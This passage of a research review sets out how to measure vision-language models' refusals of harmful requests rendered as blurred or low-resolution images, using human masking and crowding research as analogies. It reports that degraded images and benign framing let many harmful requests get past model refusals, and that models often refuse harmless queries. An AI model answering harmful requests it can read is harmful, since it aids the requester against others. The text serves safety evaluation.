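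In a second, stricter test, the model paraphrases the request and a judge decides whether the meaning is the same. This gives credit for words the model correctly inferred from context, and it can expose a model that copies words without understanding them. Liu and colleagues have evidence that this can happen. They compared nine models' accuracy on typed questions with their accuracy on questions shown as images, varying the type size and typeface in the images. Tiny or ornate type widened the gap for most models. But several still did markedly worse on images when the type was clean and ordinary, which suggests that legibility wasn't their only difficulty.

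In the third test, the model classifies the request as harmful or harmless. A model could paraphrase a harmful request correctly and still classify it as harmless. Its answer also depends on how readily it classifies any request as harmful, so the rate at which it flags harmful requests is hard to interpret without the rate at which it flags harmless ones.

Each test yields its own comprehension threshold, much as human readers have different thresholds for recognising print and for reading it at full speed. Even within one test, the threshold depends on the scoring rule. *Resolution deficits drive simulator sickness and compromise reading performance in virtual environments* (2026) penalises reading acuity by 0.01 logarithmic units for each error at the smallest readable size, so if two readers stop at the same line, the one who makes more errors there gets a worse threshold.

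The choice of comprehension test also determines what a gap can mean. If refusal fails at a higher clarity than transcription does, the model may have missed the decisive word, misunderstood the request, failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. If refusal fails at a higher clarity than recognition of harm does, the only remaining explanation is that the model recognised the harm and answered anyway, provided that it recognises harm as well when answering as when asked about it. Reporting all three thresholds shows how much of the gap each step accounts for.

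### Refused, answered or unable to read

A model can fail to comply without refusing. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) divide refusals into those where the model can't do what the user asks and those where it shouldn't. They define 16 categories and label more than 8,600 real examples by hand. A blurred harmful request can produce either kind of refusal.

Each response to a harmful request should therefore go into one of three classes:

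- **Refused:** the model declines on grounds of harm, or gives a safe partial answer that withholds the harmful part.
- **Answered:** the model helps with the request that was in the image.
- **Unable to read:** the model reports that it can't read the image, or responds to some other request that it has misread into it.

Safe partial answers could arguably have a class of their own, and a careful study would flag them and check whether reclassifying them changes its results. Refusals with no stated reason also need a flag, since they could belong to the first class or the third. Suresh and colleagues use a similar scheme for questions that an image can't answer. Their judge sorts responses into attempted answers and three types of refusal, which cite missing evidence, cite safety or give no reason. A separate flag marks responses that refuse and answer at once. These mixed responses were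 rare in the original models but reached 33% in one model after further training.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, take similar precautions with typed requests. They report the share of requests a model doesn't refuse separately from the share of harmful responses. Garbled output stays in the total but doesn't count as a failed refusal. One of their classifiers searches for safety-related words first, so they treat its count of safety-based responses as an upper limit. A keyword search would have the same bias here, since a reply about an unreadable image may contain "I can't help".

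A model's reports that it can't read an input are a poor substitute for a comprehension test. Some models almost never report this, even when they can't read the input, and others might report it as a polite way to refuse. Harmless requests of the same length and layout can help detect these refusals. If a model reads the harmless requests at 60 DPI but reports that the harmful ones are illegible, poor legibility probably isn't the reason.

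### A worked example

Consider a model whose comprehension curve is logistic, with a threshold of 40 DPI and a slope of 4 per octave. Among the requests it understands, its refusals follow a second logistic curve with the same slope and a threshold of 80 DPI, one octave higher. It never guesses or lapses, and it answers every request that it understands and doesn't refuse. If *C* is the share of requests it understands and *R* the share of those that it refuses, then

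harmful compliance = *C* × (1 − *R*)

The table shows the results in percentages. The last three columns show the three classes of response and add up to 100, apart from rounding.

| DPI | Understood (*C*) | Refused, of those understood (*R*) | Refused | Answered | Unable to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 98.2 |
| 40 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| 57 | 88.1 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 77.6 | 11.9 |
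| 80 | 98.2 | 50.0 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 1.8 |
| 160 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

As resolution increases, compliance rises from about 2% to 78% and falls back to 2%, although the comprehension and refusal curves both only rise. Compliance peaks at 57 DPI, midway between the two thresholds on the logarithmic scale. Counting every non-compliant response as a refusal would give a refusal rate of 98% at 20 DPI, where the model refused essentially no requests.

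The height of the compliance peak depends on the slopes of the curves as well as the gap between them. With a slope of 4, the peak is 53% for a gap of half an octave and 96% for a gap of two octaves. With a slope of 2, a one-octave gap also gives 53%. Two models can therefore have the same peak compliance but different gaps, which is one reason to measure the two curves as well as compliance.

Compliance would peak at 25% even if the comprehension and refusal thresholds were the same. If both were 40 DPI, the model would understand half the requests at that resolution and refuse half of those, so it would answer a quarter of all requests. A moderate peak in compliance therefore doesn't show that the refusal threshold is higher than the comprehension threshold. It might only mean that comprehension and refusal both increase gradually with resolution.

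The example can also represent models that often comply with sharp images. If the model never refuses more than 60% of what it understands, compliance still rises to about 82% near 57 DPI, but then levels off around 40% instead of returning to zero.

### Why both measures need the same requests

In the example, *R* is the refusal rate among understood requests. An experiment that measures comprehension on one set of requests and refusal on another gives only the overall refusal rate, which can mislead in two ways.

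Suppose first that the model refuses only what it understands, and that both thresholds in the example are 40 DPI. The overall refusal rate is then *C* × *R*, which reaches 50% at about 47 DPI. Comparing the overall curves would suggest a gap of about a fifth of an octave, even though there is none among the requests the model understands.

The opposite error is possible too. Suppose the overall comprehension and refusal curves are identical, and take 100 requests at their shared threshold, where the model understands 50 and refuses 50. What happens to the requests depends on how the two groups overlap:

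- If the model refuses exactly the 50 it understands, it complies with none.
- If refusal is unrelated to comprehension, it understands and refuses 25, understands and answers 25, refuses 25 without understanding them, and neither understands nor refuses the remaining 25.
- If it refuses exactly the 50 it doesn't understand, it complies with 50.

If comprehension and refusal are independent, compliance is at most 25% anywhere on the curves, because *p* × (1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half. The third case is far-fetched, but a milder version is plausible. A model might refuse a barely legible request after reading one alarming word, and answer a more legible request with mild wording.

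If the model understands a share *C* of all requests and refuses a share *Q*, the share it understands without refusing is at least *C* − *Q* and at most the smaller of *C* and 1 − *Q*. At 57 DPI in the worked example, *C* − *Q* is 78%, so separate measurements would have been enough to show that the model understands most requests without refusing them. When the two curves are close together, finding how often this happens requires scoring the same requests on both measures.

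A similar overall refusal rate can hide many changes in individual responses. Suresh and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same questions with and without a safety instruction, and its overall refusal rate fell by 1.6 points. However, 21.8% of the responses changed class, with 6.3% going from answer to refusal and 7.9% from refusal to answer. A model could likewise have the same refusal rate at two clarity levels while refusing different requests at each.

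Averaging over requests also flattens the curves. If each request has a slope of 4 but the thresholds vary between requests with a standard deviation of half an octave, the pooled curve has a slope of about 2.4 at its midpoint. A shallow refusal curve might therefore mean that the probability of refusal changes gradually with clarity for every request, or that it changes abruptly at a different clarity for each one. Sampling each request several times would distinguish these cases, because in the second, most requests would be refused either nearly always or nearly never at any given clarity.

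### Thresholds for contrast and scans that show nothing

Researchers have already run experiments of this kind on vision-language models. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) plots reading accuracy against controlled damage. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) come closest to a classical threshold measurement in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They showed models patches of filtered noise, from coarse to fine, at 160 levels of contrast, and asked whether the image contained a pattern. For each level of coarseness, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of "yes" answers and took the contrast at its 50% point as the threshold.

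They also asked the question in 25 ways, for example with "structure" instead of "pattern". The wording changed the answers considerably in some models, especially the InternVL2.5 family, and much less in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The comprehension and refusal tests must use different instructions, so some of the gap between their thresholds could come from wording alone. Researchers should run each test with several wordings and check whether the gap is larger than the spread of thresholds within each test.

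Their curve has no guess rate or lapse rate, so it has to start at 0% and end at 100%. If a model answers "yes" to a blank image a fifth of the time, the curve can't fit its responses, and the estimated threshold would be too low. The lowest contrast level was zero, so the experiment already included the blank trials needed to estimate a guess rate.

*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) tested three models on medical images degraded with noise or blur at 15 steps, from clean to completely black. The models could answer or abstain. Only MedGemma answered enough clean images correctly and confidently for the researchers to track its answers as the images got worse.

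MedGemma correctly answered 37 of 128 yes-or-no questions about radiology images at every level of noise, including on a black image. The correct answer to 34 of those 37 was "no". Across all 128 questions, it responded to the black image with "no" 81 times and "yes" 32 times, and abstained 15 times. Its accuracy curve would therefore level off well above zero even with no visual information. With harmful requests, a model may similarly guess the content of an unreadable request from the typed instruction or the surrounding text. Testing the model on an image that keeps the role-play scenario but omits the request shows how often this happens.

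MedGemma's abstention rate varied just as much. With black images, it abstained on all 256 eye scans but gave the same diagnosis for all 346 photographs of skin lesions. When Hao and Floresca listed the options in reverse order, it abstained on none of the blacked-out eye scans. A model's statement that it can't see something evidently depends on the format of the question as well as on the image.

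Selecting cases by their results on clean images can also exaggerate the effect of degradation. Each of the 128 radiology questions was chosen because MedGemma had answered it confidently and correctly with a clean image. When the options were reversed and the image was still clean, only 67% met that standard, so a third of the cases would have appeared to fail without any degradation. Keeping only requests that a model refused once when they were sharp would create the same problem. Some of those refusals would be due to chance, so the refusal rate would drop on the next run even if the images stayed sharp. To see how much of the drop is due to selection, a researcher could select requests in one set of runs and measure refusals in another that includes the sharp images again.

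### A full design

The items should come in pairs, a harmful request and a harmless one that differs only in the decisive words. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses matched sets of four to separate refusals based on safety from refusals based on lack of knowledge. Harmless partners show whether a model refuses more because it detects harm or because it distrusts poor images in general. They also help detect overcaution, since safety-trained models often refuse harmless queries, as *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. Because both members of a pair share most of their words, a difference in how often a model can paraphrase them suggests that the decisive words are responsible.

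Every request should be presented as typed text, as a sharp image, and as images at many levels of degradation. Song and colleagues' nine resolutions are up to an octave (a doubling) apart, but a curve with a slope of 4 makes most of its rise within one octave. Quarter-octave steps from 15 to 300 DPI would require 18 levels. Some of these levels should be well into the upper plateau, because Wichmann and Hill found that points with high success rates provide the most information about the curve, as long as the fit allows for lapses.

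Several kinds of degradation are necessary because each has side effects. Lowering the resolution, for example, can also reduce the number of image tokens. It makes more sense to compare kinds of degradation at equal comprehension than at equal pixel damage. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues kept the total distortion constant and still found that object recognition accuracy depended on whether they had damaged fine or coarse detail. The stage at which images are degraded also matters. When Hao and Floresca degraded images after resizing them for the model instead of before, the level at which MedGemma became unreliable moved by one or two steps.

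The model then gets four tasks for each image: respond to the request, transcribe it, paraphrase it and judge whether it is harmful. Each task should have its own conversation. Song and colleagues restored refusals by having models transcribe and assess an image before answering, so asking a comprehension question first would alter the behaviour being studied. Asking it afterwards doesn't affect the response, but the model can then infer the request from its own reply. Separate conversations also have a drawback, because a model may read an image more carefully when its task is to transcribe it. Asking the question afterwards in a small part of the experiment would show whether this changes the comprehension curve.

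With 200 pairs, 18 levels, three kinds of degradation, four tasks and five samples of each, the experiment needs 432,000 responses. Collecting that many is feasible with models but would not be with human observers. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues' design called for 40,000 answers from each model at each level of coarseness. If the budget is too small, it is better to cut repeated samples than requests. When two responses to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, five samples provide only as much information as 1.7 independent observations, and no number of samples provides more than two would.

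## Masking: responding to what one cannot report

In many masking experiments, people report what they saw, for example by judging which way an arrow pointed. The experimenter also measures how the arrow affects another response, usually the speed of a key press. The arrow can affect the key press even when people can hardly report its direction. Researchers still disagree about whether this happens without any awareness of the arrow.

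### How one image hides another

In backward masking, a pattern called a mask appears just after a briefly shown target. It can dull the target's brightness, shape or colour, or make the target vanish. In *Sensorimotor supremacy*, Ansorge, Neumann and colleagues (2008) infer from such results that conscious vision is slow, since what a person sees can still change 100 to 250 milliseconds (ms) after the target appears.

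Metacontrast is a form of backward masking in which a hollow mask fits closely around the target's outer edge without covering it. Researchers usually vary the delay between the start of the target and the start of the mask. With most masks, the target becomes easier to see as this delay grows. But metacontrast sometimes produces a U-shaped curve, as Schmidt, Haberkamp and Schmidt (2011) explain in *Dos and don’ts in response priming research*. The target is then fairly visible at very short delays, hard to see at around 50 ms, and visible again at longer delays.

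Ansorge and colleagues describe an early experiment by Fehrer and Raab, who asked people to respond whenever a stimulus appeared. People responded as efficiently to masked targets as to visible ones. But every stimulus called for the same response, so people may have been reacting to the mask, with the target serving only as a warning that the mask was coming.

Klotz and Neumann ruled out this explanation with two responses. Participants saw a square and a diamond side by side. Half pressed the key on the square's side, and half pressed the key on the diamond's side. Just before, a smaller square and diamond had appeared in the same two places, hidden by metacontrast. Compared with a neutral condition, people responded faster when the hidden shapes were on the same sides as the visible ones, and slower when they were on opposite sides. A warning alone would have sped up responses equally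 in all conditions. Psychologists call this effect response priming, and the hidden stimulus the prime.

### The arrow experiments

*Different time courses for visual perception and action priming* (Vorberg, Mattler and colleagues, 2003) compared priming and visibility over a range of delays between a prime and its mask. The prime was a small arrow, and the mask was a larger arrow that followed it. Participants pressed a key as fast as they could to indicate the direction of the larger arrow. The priming effect is the difference in response time between trials where the two arrows pointed in opposite directions and trials where they pointed the same way. In a separate task, participants judged the direction of the prime.

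Thomas Schmidt, who took part in the study, describes it in *Measuring unconscious cognition* (2008). In one experiment the prime lasted 17 ms and the mask 140 ms. Each participant judged the prime's direction on more than 3,000 trials and did no better than chance. With 3,000 two-way choices, the sampling error on a score of 50% is about 1.8 points either way, so no participant's true accuracy is likely to have been much above 52%. The primes still sped up or slowed responses to the larger arrow, and the effect grew with the delay.

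In another experiment, Vorberg and colleagues combined primes of 14 and 42 ms with masks of 14 and 42 ms, which changed how visibility depended on the delay:

- With a 14-ms prime and a 42-ms mask, identification was poor and improved slightly as the delay grew.
- With a 14-ms prime and a 14-ms mask, it was better.
- With a 42-ms prime and a 14-ms mask, it was nearly perfect.
- With a 42-ms prime and a 42-ms mask, it fell markedly as the delay grew, then rose again. (Schmidt's text gives 14 ms for this mask, evidently a slip, because it has just reported nearly perfect identification for that pairing.)

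Priming increased steadily with the delay in every case. So where the last curve fell, the prime affected responses more and more while people got worse at identifying it.

Priming probably grows with the delay because the prime starts the response assigned to it, and a longer delay gives that response more time to develop before the mask takes over. Schmidt describes pointing experiments that show this. Two hidden primes, one red and one green, came before two larger coloured rings, and participants pointed to the ring of a given colour. When the primes' colours were reversed relative to the rings, the finger set off towards the wrong ring and then changed course. The earliest part of the priming effect was the same for every delay and every type of mask, so only the prime was guiding the finger at that stage.

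Schmidt explains why report fails while priming survives by drawing on the neuroscientists Lamme and Roelfsema. They proposed that the signal from a new image sweeps forward through most of the cortex within about 150 ms, and that each area passes it on before feedback from other areas can arrive. This first sweep could be enough to start a key press. Seeing the image consciously would require the later feedback, which a mask disrupts. Schmidt considers the role of feedback in awareness unsettled.

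The finding that people identified the primes only at chance has not held up as well as the priming effect. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the long mask in *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*. They were concerned that the original participants, who had little practice, might have misunderstood the identification task or given up on it, so they trained their six participants thoroughly and mixed in easy trials with a delay of 300 ms. They also used Bayesian tests, which can provide evidence that someone performs at chance, whereas conventional tests can only fail to find evidence against it.

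All six participants showed priming at every delay from 25 to 75 ms, and none showed it at 12.5 ms. Their ability to identify the prime varied much more. One person was above chance at every delay, while another stayed at chance up to 50 ms. As a group they were slightly above chance at the shortest delays and improved as the delay grew. Only three of the six ever showed priming at a delay where they identified the prime at chance. The replication didn't test the pairing for which identification had fallen as priming rose, and that earlier result is the better evidence that priming doesn't simply follow visibility.

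### Two thresholds for not seeing

Whether these people were unaware of the prime depends on how one defines awareness. In their review *New methods, old questions*, Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025) distinguish two thresholds. A person is below the objective threshold when they perform at chance in a forced choice, such as between left and right. They are below the subjective threshold when they report seeing nothing. Someone who reports seeing nothing but guesses correctly 60% of the time is below the subjective threshold and above the objective one. Both thresholds mark where awareness supposedly begins, whereas the comprehension and refusal thresholds are halfway up their curves.

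The subjective threshold is the older idea. In the 1880s, Peirce and Jastrow had people compare pressures on a finger and rate their experience from 0 to 3. Even when people reported no awareness of a difference, they chose correctly more often than chance. In 1960 the psychologist Charles Eriksen objected that such reports may show only how cautious people are. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* (2024) calls this the criterion problem. A person who reports not seeing a stimulus may have seen nothing, or may have seen it too faintly to meet their own standard for "seen".

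The objective threshold doesn't rely on people's own standards, but researchers have to show that performance is at chance. Jimenez and colleagues describe an early claim that people process the meaning of hidden words. Participants counted as unaware if they scored below 60%, although chance was 50%. Other researchers who applied a stricter limit couldn't reproduce the result.

Sceptics therefore offer a simpler explanation of priming, which is that people may be faintly aware of the prime, and response times may be sensitive enough to show it while the identification test isn't. Schmidt compares such a test to an old barometer whose needle sticks when the air pressure changes slightly. Some sceptics argue that conscious perception alone should be the default explanation, and that anyone who claims there is also unconscious perception has to prove it.

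Faint awareness alone is a hard way to explain the curve on which identification falls while priming rises. If both depended only on faint awareness, and more awareness never worsened either, a longer delay couldn't lower identification and raise priming.

Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues also compared the two measures directly by calculating how well response times alone would reveal the prime's direction. They counted a trial as correct if the response was faster than the median when the arrows matched, or slower when they didn't. This put priming on the same percentage scale as identification, and every participant had at least one delay at which priming scored higher. The comparison supports unconscious priming only if the identification test is at least as sensitive to awareness as response times are. The researchers state this as an assumption, which sceptics may not accept.

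Another reply is that the objective measure is unreliable because unconscious processing may help people guess. *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* (2024) reports that primes people rated as invisible affected only their faster responses, whereas visible primes affected both fast and slow responses. People still guessed a property of the "invisible" primes better than chance. If those primes were processed differently, an above-chance score doesn't prove awareness. Jimenez and colleagues point out that the "invisible" primes may just have produced a signal too weak to affect slow responses.

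The two thresholds also may not differ in any regular way. The review cites evidence that reports can lag behind forced choices, that the reverse can happen, and that the two can agree once they are on the same scale. The experiments provide strong evidence that primes people can barely identify still affect their responses, but weaker evidence that people are completely unaware of those primes.

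### Different ways of hiding a stimulus

How much processing survives also depends on how the experimenter hides the stimulus. *Comparing unconscious processing during continuous flash suppression and meta-contrast masking* (Peremen and Lamy, 2014) tested the two methods with similar arrows. In continuous flash suppression, one eye sees a rapidly changing display of coloured rectangles, which can keep an image shown to the other eye out of awareness for seconds. On each trial, participants responded to the visible arrow and then rated how well they had seen the prime, from 0 ("I saw nothing at all") to 3.

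On trials rated 0, the priming effect was 49 ms with metacontrast. With flash suppression it was about 4 ms in one experiment and 6 ms in another, neither distinguishable from zero. The results might have differed simply because one method hid the arrow more thoroughly, so in the second flash suppression experiment Peremen and Lamy adjusted the display until people gave a rating of 0 about as often as they had with metacontrast. They gave that rating on 31% of trials, compared with 37% at the metacontrast delay where the arrow was hardest to see. Clearly visible primes had similar effects under both methods, 82 ms with flash suppression and 94 ms with metacontrast.

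The comparison isn't perfect, because the prime came 200 ms before the target with flash suppression and at most 118 ms before it with metacontrast. Still, the difference is large, and it means that people respond to what they can't report with some methods but not others. A researcher who had used only flash suppression might have concluded that priming requires awareness. Peremen and Lamy give the extreme example of a blindfold, which would prevent unconscious processing as well as conscious perception.

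The effect of awareness also depends on the kind of processing. Avneon and Lamy (2019) compared priming based on a learned link between a stimulus and a response with priming based on meaning. Awareness of the prime made no difference to the first kind but greatly strengthened the second. The arrow experiments used simple shapes, each assigned to a key, so they are a poor guide to how sentence meaning is processed.

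### The reversed order in models

In masking, people can't report the prime, but it still affects their key presses. Models show the reverse pattern with degraded requests, which they can still read but often fail to refuse. At 120 DPI, Qwen3-VL-32B transcribed 98% of the words in Song and colleagues' images but complied with 81% of the requests.

| | Masking in people | Degraded requests in models |
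|---|---|---|
| Report | Judging the prime's direction | Transcribing the request |
| Other response | A faster or slower key press | Refusing the request |
| What fails first | Usually the report | The refusal |
| What the other response depends on | A simple shape or direction | The meaning of the words |
| How the experimenter lowers visibility | Adding a mask and leaving the prime intact | Degrading the request itself |

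Priming depends on a recently learned rule, so the idea that priming is automatic and refusal is trained does not by itself explain the reversal. In Klotz and Neumann's experiment, the same hidden shapes biased people looking for the square towards the left key and people looking for the diamond towards the right key. Like refusal, priming is a learned response to a category of stimulus, and neither requires anyone to ask what the stimulus was.

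People can also show the same order as the models, identifying a stimulus that doesn't affect their other responses. At the 12.5-ms delay, two of Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues' six participants identified the prime better than chance, although it had no effect on their response times. For one of these two, a direct comparison gave moderate evidence that identification was the better measure. At 300 ms, identification was better in all six. Which response fails first evidently depends on the conditions, so the reversed order doesn't by itself make the comparison with models worthless.

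A stronger objection is that the explanation of masking doesn't apply to models. At 12.5 ms the prime probably fails to affect the key press because the mask follows too soon. On Schmidt's account, a mask hides the prime by interrupting feedback that would have arrived later. A model receives the whole blurred image at once, with no second image to interrupt its processing. Blurring therefore has no counterpart to the delay between prime and mask, which is the variable that separates priming from report in the arrow experiments.

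Blurring an image also resembles fading or shortening the prime, which Schmidt and colleagues advise against because it weakens priming and identification together and makes the two look more closely related than they are. They recommend leaving the prime intact and changing only the mask. For a model, the equivalent would be to keep the image of the request fixed and change something else in the input. Li and colleagues' results on ten open models come close to this. The models refused clear harmful text in an image far less often when the typed question was benign than when it was neutral, although the text was equally legible. Refusal can therefore fall without any loss of clarity, but the typed question may have changed how the models interpreted their task, which a mask doesn't do.

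Avneon and Lamy's results suggest that people process meaning less well when they lack awareness of what they see. Refusal depends on meaning, so a similar loss in a model could explain a failure to refuse, but only when the model improvised a harmful answer from the gist or missed the word that made the request harmful. A model that gives a useful answer to a blurred request has processed its meaning well enough to answer it.

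The advice on matching the two tasks carries over better. Schmidt criticises a well-known experiment in which hidden digits affected how fast people judged whether a visible digit was above or below five. To test awareness, the researchers asked people to detect the hidden digits and to tell them from letters. Neither test required people to judge whether the hidden digit was above or below five, the information that produced the priming effect. Comparing transcription with refusal creates a similar mismatch. Classifying requests as harmful or harmless matches refusal more closely, because refusal depends on that judgment.

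### What models predict about their own failures

Research on models has no exact counterpart to a person reporting that they saw nothing. The closest is *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, November 2026), which tested 27 open models and six proprietary ones. Kim and Moon showed each model three example questions with images at one level of degradation and asked what percentage of 100 such questions it would answer correctly. They then measured its actual accuracy. They lowered the resolution in six steps, down to 1/32 of the original width and height, and also tested blur, noise, compression and partial covering.

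Most models misjudged how much degradation would hurt them. With blur, 24 of the 25 open models in that test expected their accuracy to fall, and 23 expected too large a fall, often to zero. This doesn't show that the models saw more than they expected to, although it resembles a person who reports seeing nothing and still chooses correctly. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, so a model that sees nothing can still guess some of the answers, and a prediction of zero may only mean that the model didn't allow for guessing.

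Lower resolution could produce the opposite error. GLM-4.6V-Flash, which Kim and Moon present as a typical open model, predicted a smaller drop than actually occurred. The proprietary models predicted their drops more accurately. Across four kinds of degradation, the errors of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were two and three points larger, respectively, than those of a forecast based on other models' average drop. The open models' errors were 15 points larger on average.

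Kim and Moon also measured the probability each model assigned to its own answers as it gave them. Across kinds of task, these probabilities tracked a model's particular weaknesses better than its predictions did. After removing what other models' accuracy would already predict, the correlation averaged 0.26 for the answer probabilities, based on five questions of each kind, and 0.12 for the predictions. It was only 0.13 when they asked models right after an answer how likely it was to be correct. As in masking, the model's behaviour carries information that its reports mostly leave out. The evidence is weaker for lower resolution, where the averages were 0.23 for the probabilities and 0.13 for the predictions, but the margins of error overlap widely.

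The models made these predictions in advance, for a whole class of questions, whereas Peremen and Lamy's participants rated each prime's visibility just after it appeared. Kim and Moon also didn't study refusals. To find a subjective threshold for harmful requests, a researcher could have the model rate the legibility of each image in a separate conversation. Some of the images could be blank to give the model a reference point for a rating of 0, just as Peremen and Lamy left out the prime on 5% of trials.

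The researcher could then compare these ratings with the model's transcriptions and refusals of the same images. If the model stopped refusing while it still rated the text as clear, low legibility ratings would not explain the change. If it stopped refusing when it began to rate the text as unreadable, but still transcribed it correctly, it would resemble Peirce and Jastrow's participants, who chose correctly while reporting that they noticed nothing.

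## Crowding: seeing something without identifying it

A letter crowded by its neighbours stays visible but can't be identified, whereas a mask can make an arrow disappear. *Crowding is unlike ordinary masking* (Pelli, Palomares and Majaj, 2004) quotes an observer who kept seeing an "A" when the test alphabet had none. Under crowding, observers can still do the simpler task, detecting the letter, but not the harder one, identifying it. Models show the same order when they can read a blurred request but don't refuse it, so crowding seems a closer match than masking.

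### Detecting a letter and identifying it

In Pelli and colleagues' main experiments, people looked at a small black square. A faint letter appeared 4 degrees to its right (about 2.8 cm at a reading distance of 40 cm) for a fifth of a second, between two letters of much higher contrast. In the identification task, people picked the faint letter from a list of ten. In the detection task, two pairs of flanking letters appeared one after the other, and people reported which pair had the faint letter between them. A computer program adjusted the faint letter's contrast to find the level at which people answered correctly 82% of the time.

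Nearby flankers raised the contrast people needed to identify the letter about tenfold, and the contrast they needed to detect it about threefold. Each ratio compares results on the same task with and without flankers. This matters because 82% correct is a different level of performance in each task. Guessing gives 10% in the identification task and 50% in the detection task, so 82% is 80% of the way from guessing to perfect in identification, but 64% of the way in detection. A study of models could likewise measure how far clutter moves the comprehension and refusal thresholds from their values without clutter.

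Flankers stopped affecting identification when their centres were about 1.3 degrees, or four letter widths, from the letter's. This critical spacing depended almost entirely on eccentricity, which is how far the letter is from the point where the person is looking. It was roughly half the eccentricity, though as little as 0.3 times in some of the data. It stayed near 1.2 degrees when the researchers enlarged all the letters sixfold, and it hardly changed when they enlarged only the flankers or used four of them instead of two. Strasburger (2020), in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, counts the half-the-eccentricity rule among seven common statements about crowding that are not quite true, but the broad pattern is well established.

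The critical spacing for detection was similar at 4 degrees, but unlike the spacing for identification, it grew with the size of the letters and stayed the same when they appeared farther from the point of gaze. Pelli and colleagues therefore treat the threefold effect on detection as ordinary masking, in which the flankers stimulate the same detectors as the target. They reserve the term "crowding" for the effect on identification.

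This difference is also their test for new cases. The effect is crowding if the critical spacing grows with eccentricity regardless of letter size, and ordinary masking if it grows with letter size regardless of eccentricity. A reader can try this on a printed page by looking progressively closer to the target letter. Crowding should stop once the gaze is less than twice as far from the letter as the letter is from its neighbour, whereas ordinary masking should continue. Moving the page nearer or farther while looking at the same point should affect neither, because size, spacing and eccentricity all change together.

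### How parts end up in the wrong letter

Pelli and colleagues explain crowding with two stages. In the first, many independent detectors each respond to one simple feature, such as a stroke at a certain angle. The second stage combines the features within a region to identify the letter. Near the point of gaze, these regions can be as small as a letter. Farther out, even the smallest regions are too large, so the second stage includes strokes from neighbouring letters and produces a jumble.

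The effect of the flankers' contrast supports this account. Flankers had no effect until their contrast reached about 0.1, roughly the level at which people can identify an isolated letter, and they had their full effect at 0.25. Both values were the same at every spacing. If flankers acted directly on the target's detectors, distant flankers should have needed more contrast to have any effect. It seems instead that separate detectors register each flanker, and that crowding occurs after this detection.

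The account also explains why people can still make some judgments about crowded objects. They could tell whether a striped patch leaned 45 degrees left or right unless other patches overlapped it, since a single detector is enough for that judgment. In other researchers' experiments, crowding did impair fine judgments of tilt, which require comparing several detectors. Even when people can't report a crowded patch's tilt, the patch makes them temporarily less sensitive to that tilt, so some earlier stage of processing must have registered it.

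Other researchers explain the second stage differently. People asked for the middle letter often report one of its neighbours. According to substitution accounts, they identify all the letters but lose track of where each one was. In the simplest version, described in *Pooling of continuous features provides a unifying account of crowding* (2016), each answer depends on only one letter, either the target or a neighbour, so it shouldn't matter how similar the two are. Rosenholtz, Yu and Keshvari (2019), in *Challenges to pooling models of crowding*, reply that combining features over a region can also produce these errors, if the visual system keeps many statistics about each region (perhaps a thousand) instead of one average.

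Both accounts have more trouble explaining grouping. In *Beyond Bouma's window*, Doerig, Bornet and colleagues (2019) describe a task in which people judge which way one short line is offset from another. A square around the lines makes this much harder. Adding more squares on either side makes it easier again, even though some are far outside the critical spacing. If people merely mixed up nearby features, the extra squares should make the task harder still. Doerig and colleagues tested many models on such displays. Models that combined only nearby features reproduced the difficulty caused by one square but not the improvement from adding more, and a step that grouped elements into larger figures helped a great deal. The review, which shares an author (Rosenholtz) with this paper, still concludes that a rich pooling model could describe the information people lose.

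Grouping may also affect what people report more than what they can see. *Grouping and Crowding Affect Target Appearance over Different Spatial Scales* (Sayim and Cavanagh, 2013) found that flankers with matching orientations reduced crowding even when they were too far away to cause it. In two further experiments, grouping strongly biased people's reports but did not change their sensitivity.

Cicchini, D'Errico and Burr (2022) make a more radical proposal in *Crowding results from optimal integration of visual targets with contextual information*. They argue that crowding is a side effect of a sensible strategy, in which people blend an unreliable target with its more reliable neighbours because neighbouring things in natural scenes tend to be alike. If so, flankers should lower the overall error rate in judgments of tilt. *Failure to replicate a superiority effect in crowding* (2025) reports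 that flankers only harmed performance, although it agrees that crowding doesn't permanently destroy information.

### When detection fails too

Crowding sometimes impairs detection, and the evidence that it usually doesn't is thinner than textbooks suggest. Pelli and colleagues tested one person to show that the critical spacing for detection doesn't depend on eccentricity, and two to show that it grows with letter size. They also define crowding partly by how critical spacing behaves, so they classify any effect on detection as masking if its critical spacing depends on letter size and not eccentricity, however large the effect is.

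Later work gives some support. In *Music-reading expertise alters visual spatial resolution for musical notation* (2012), extra lines and notes around a note didn't affect how well twelve people who couldn't read music detected it, but did make it harder for them to identify. *Masking, crowding, and grouping* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Martinovic, 2022) measured masking and crowding in 40 people with the same grid of nine striped patches. People with a wide spatial window for masking tended to have a wide one for crowding. But the two windows didn't change together as the grid moved away from the point of gaze, which suggests that masking and crowding work over different distances.

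People can nevertheless miss whole items. *Hidden by bias* (Yildirim, Coates and Sayim, 2021) tested this by showing people three closely spaced lines, 10 degrees from the point of gaze, and asking what they saw. Nearly 62% reported two lines. When trials with the same three lines were mixed with trials showing other numbers of lines, from one to five, people reported two in only 6% of the three-line trials and overestimated the number on average, apparently because they could compare the three lines with the clearer displays of one or two. Yildirim and colleagues distinguish this effect from crowding, but it occurs in similar conditions. A typical crowding experiment wouldn't reveal it because experimenters don't ask how many items people saw.

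A comprehension test for models could miss lost words in the same way. If the model chooses between several versions of a request, it learns from the options what to expect. A free paraphrase is more likely to show that a word has gone missing.

### Crowded words and their meanings

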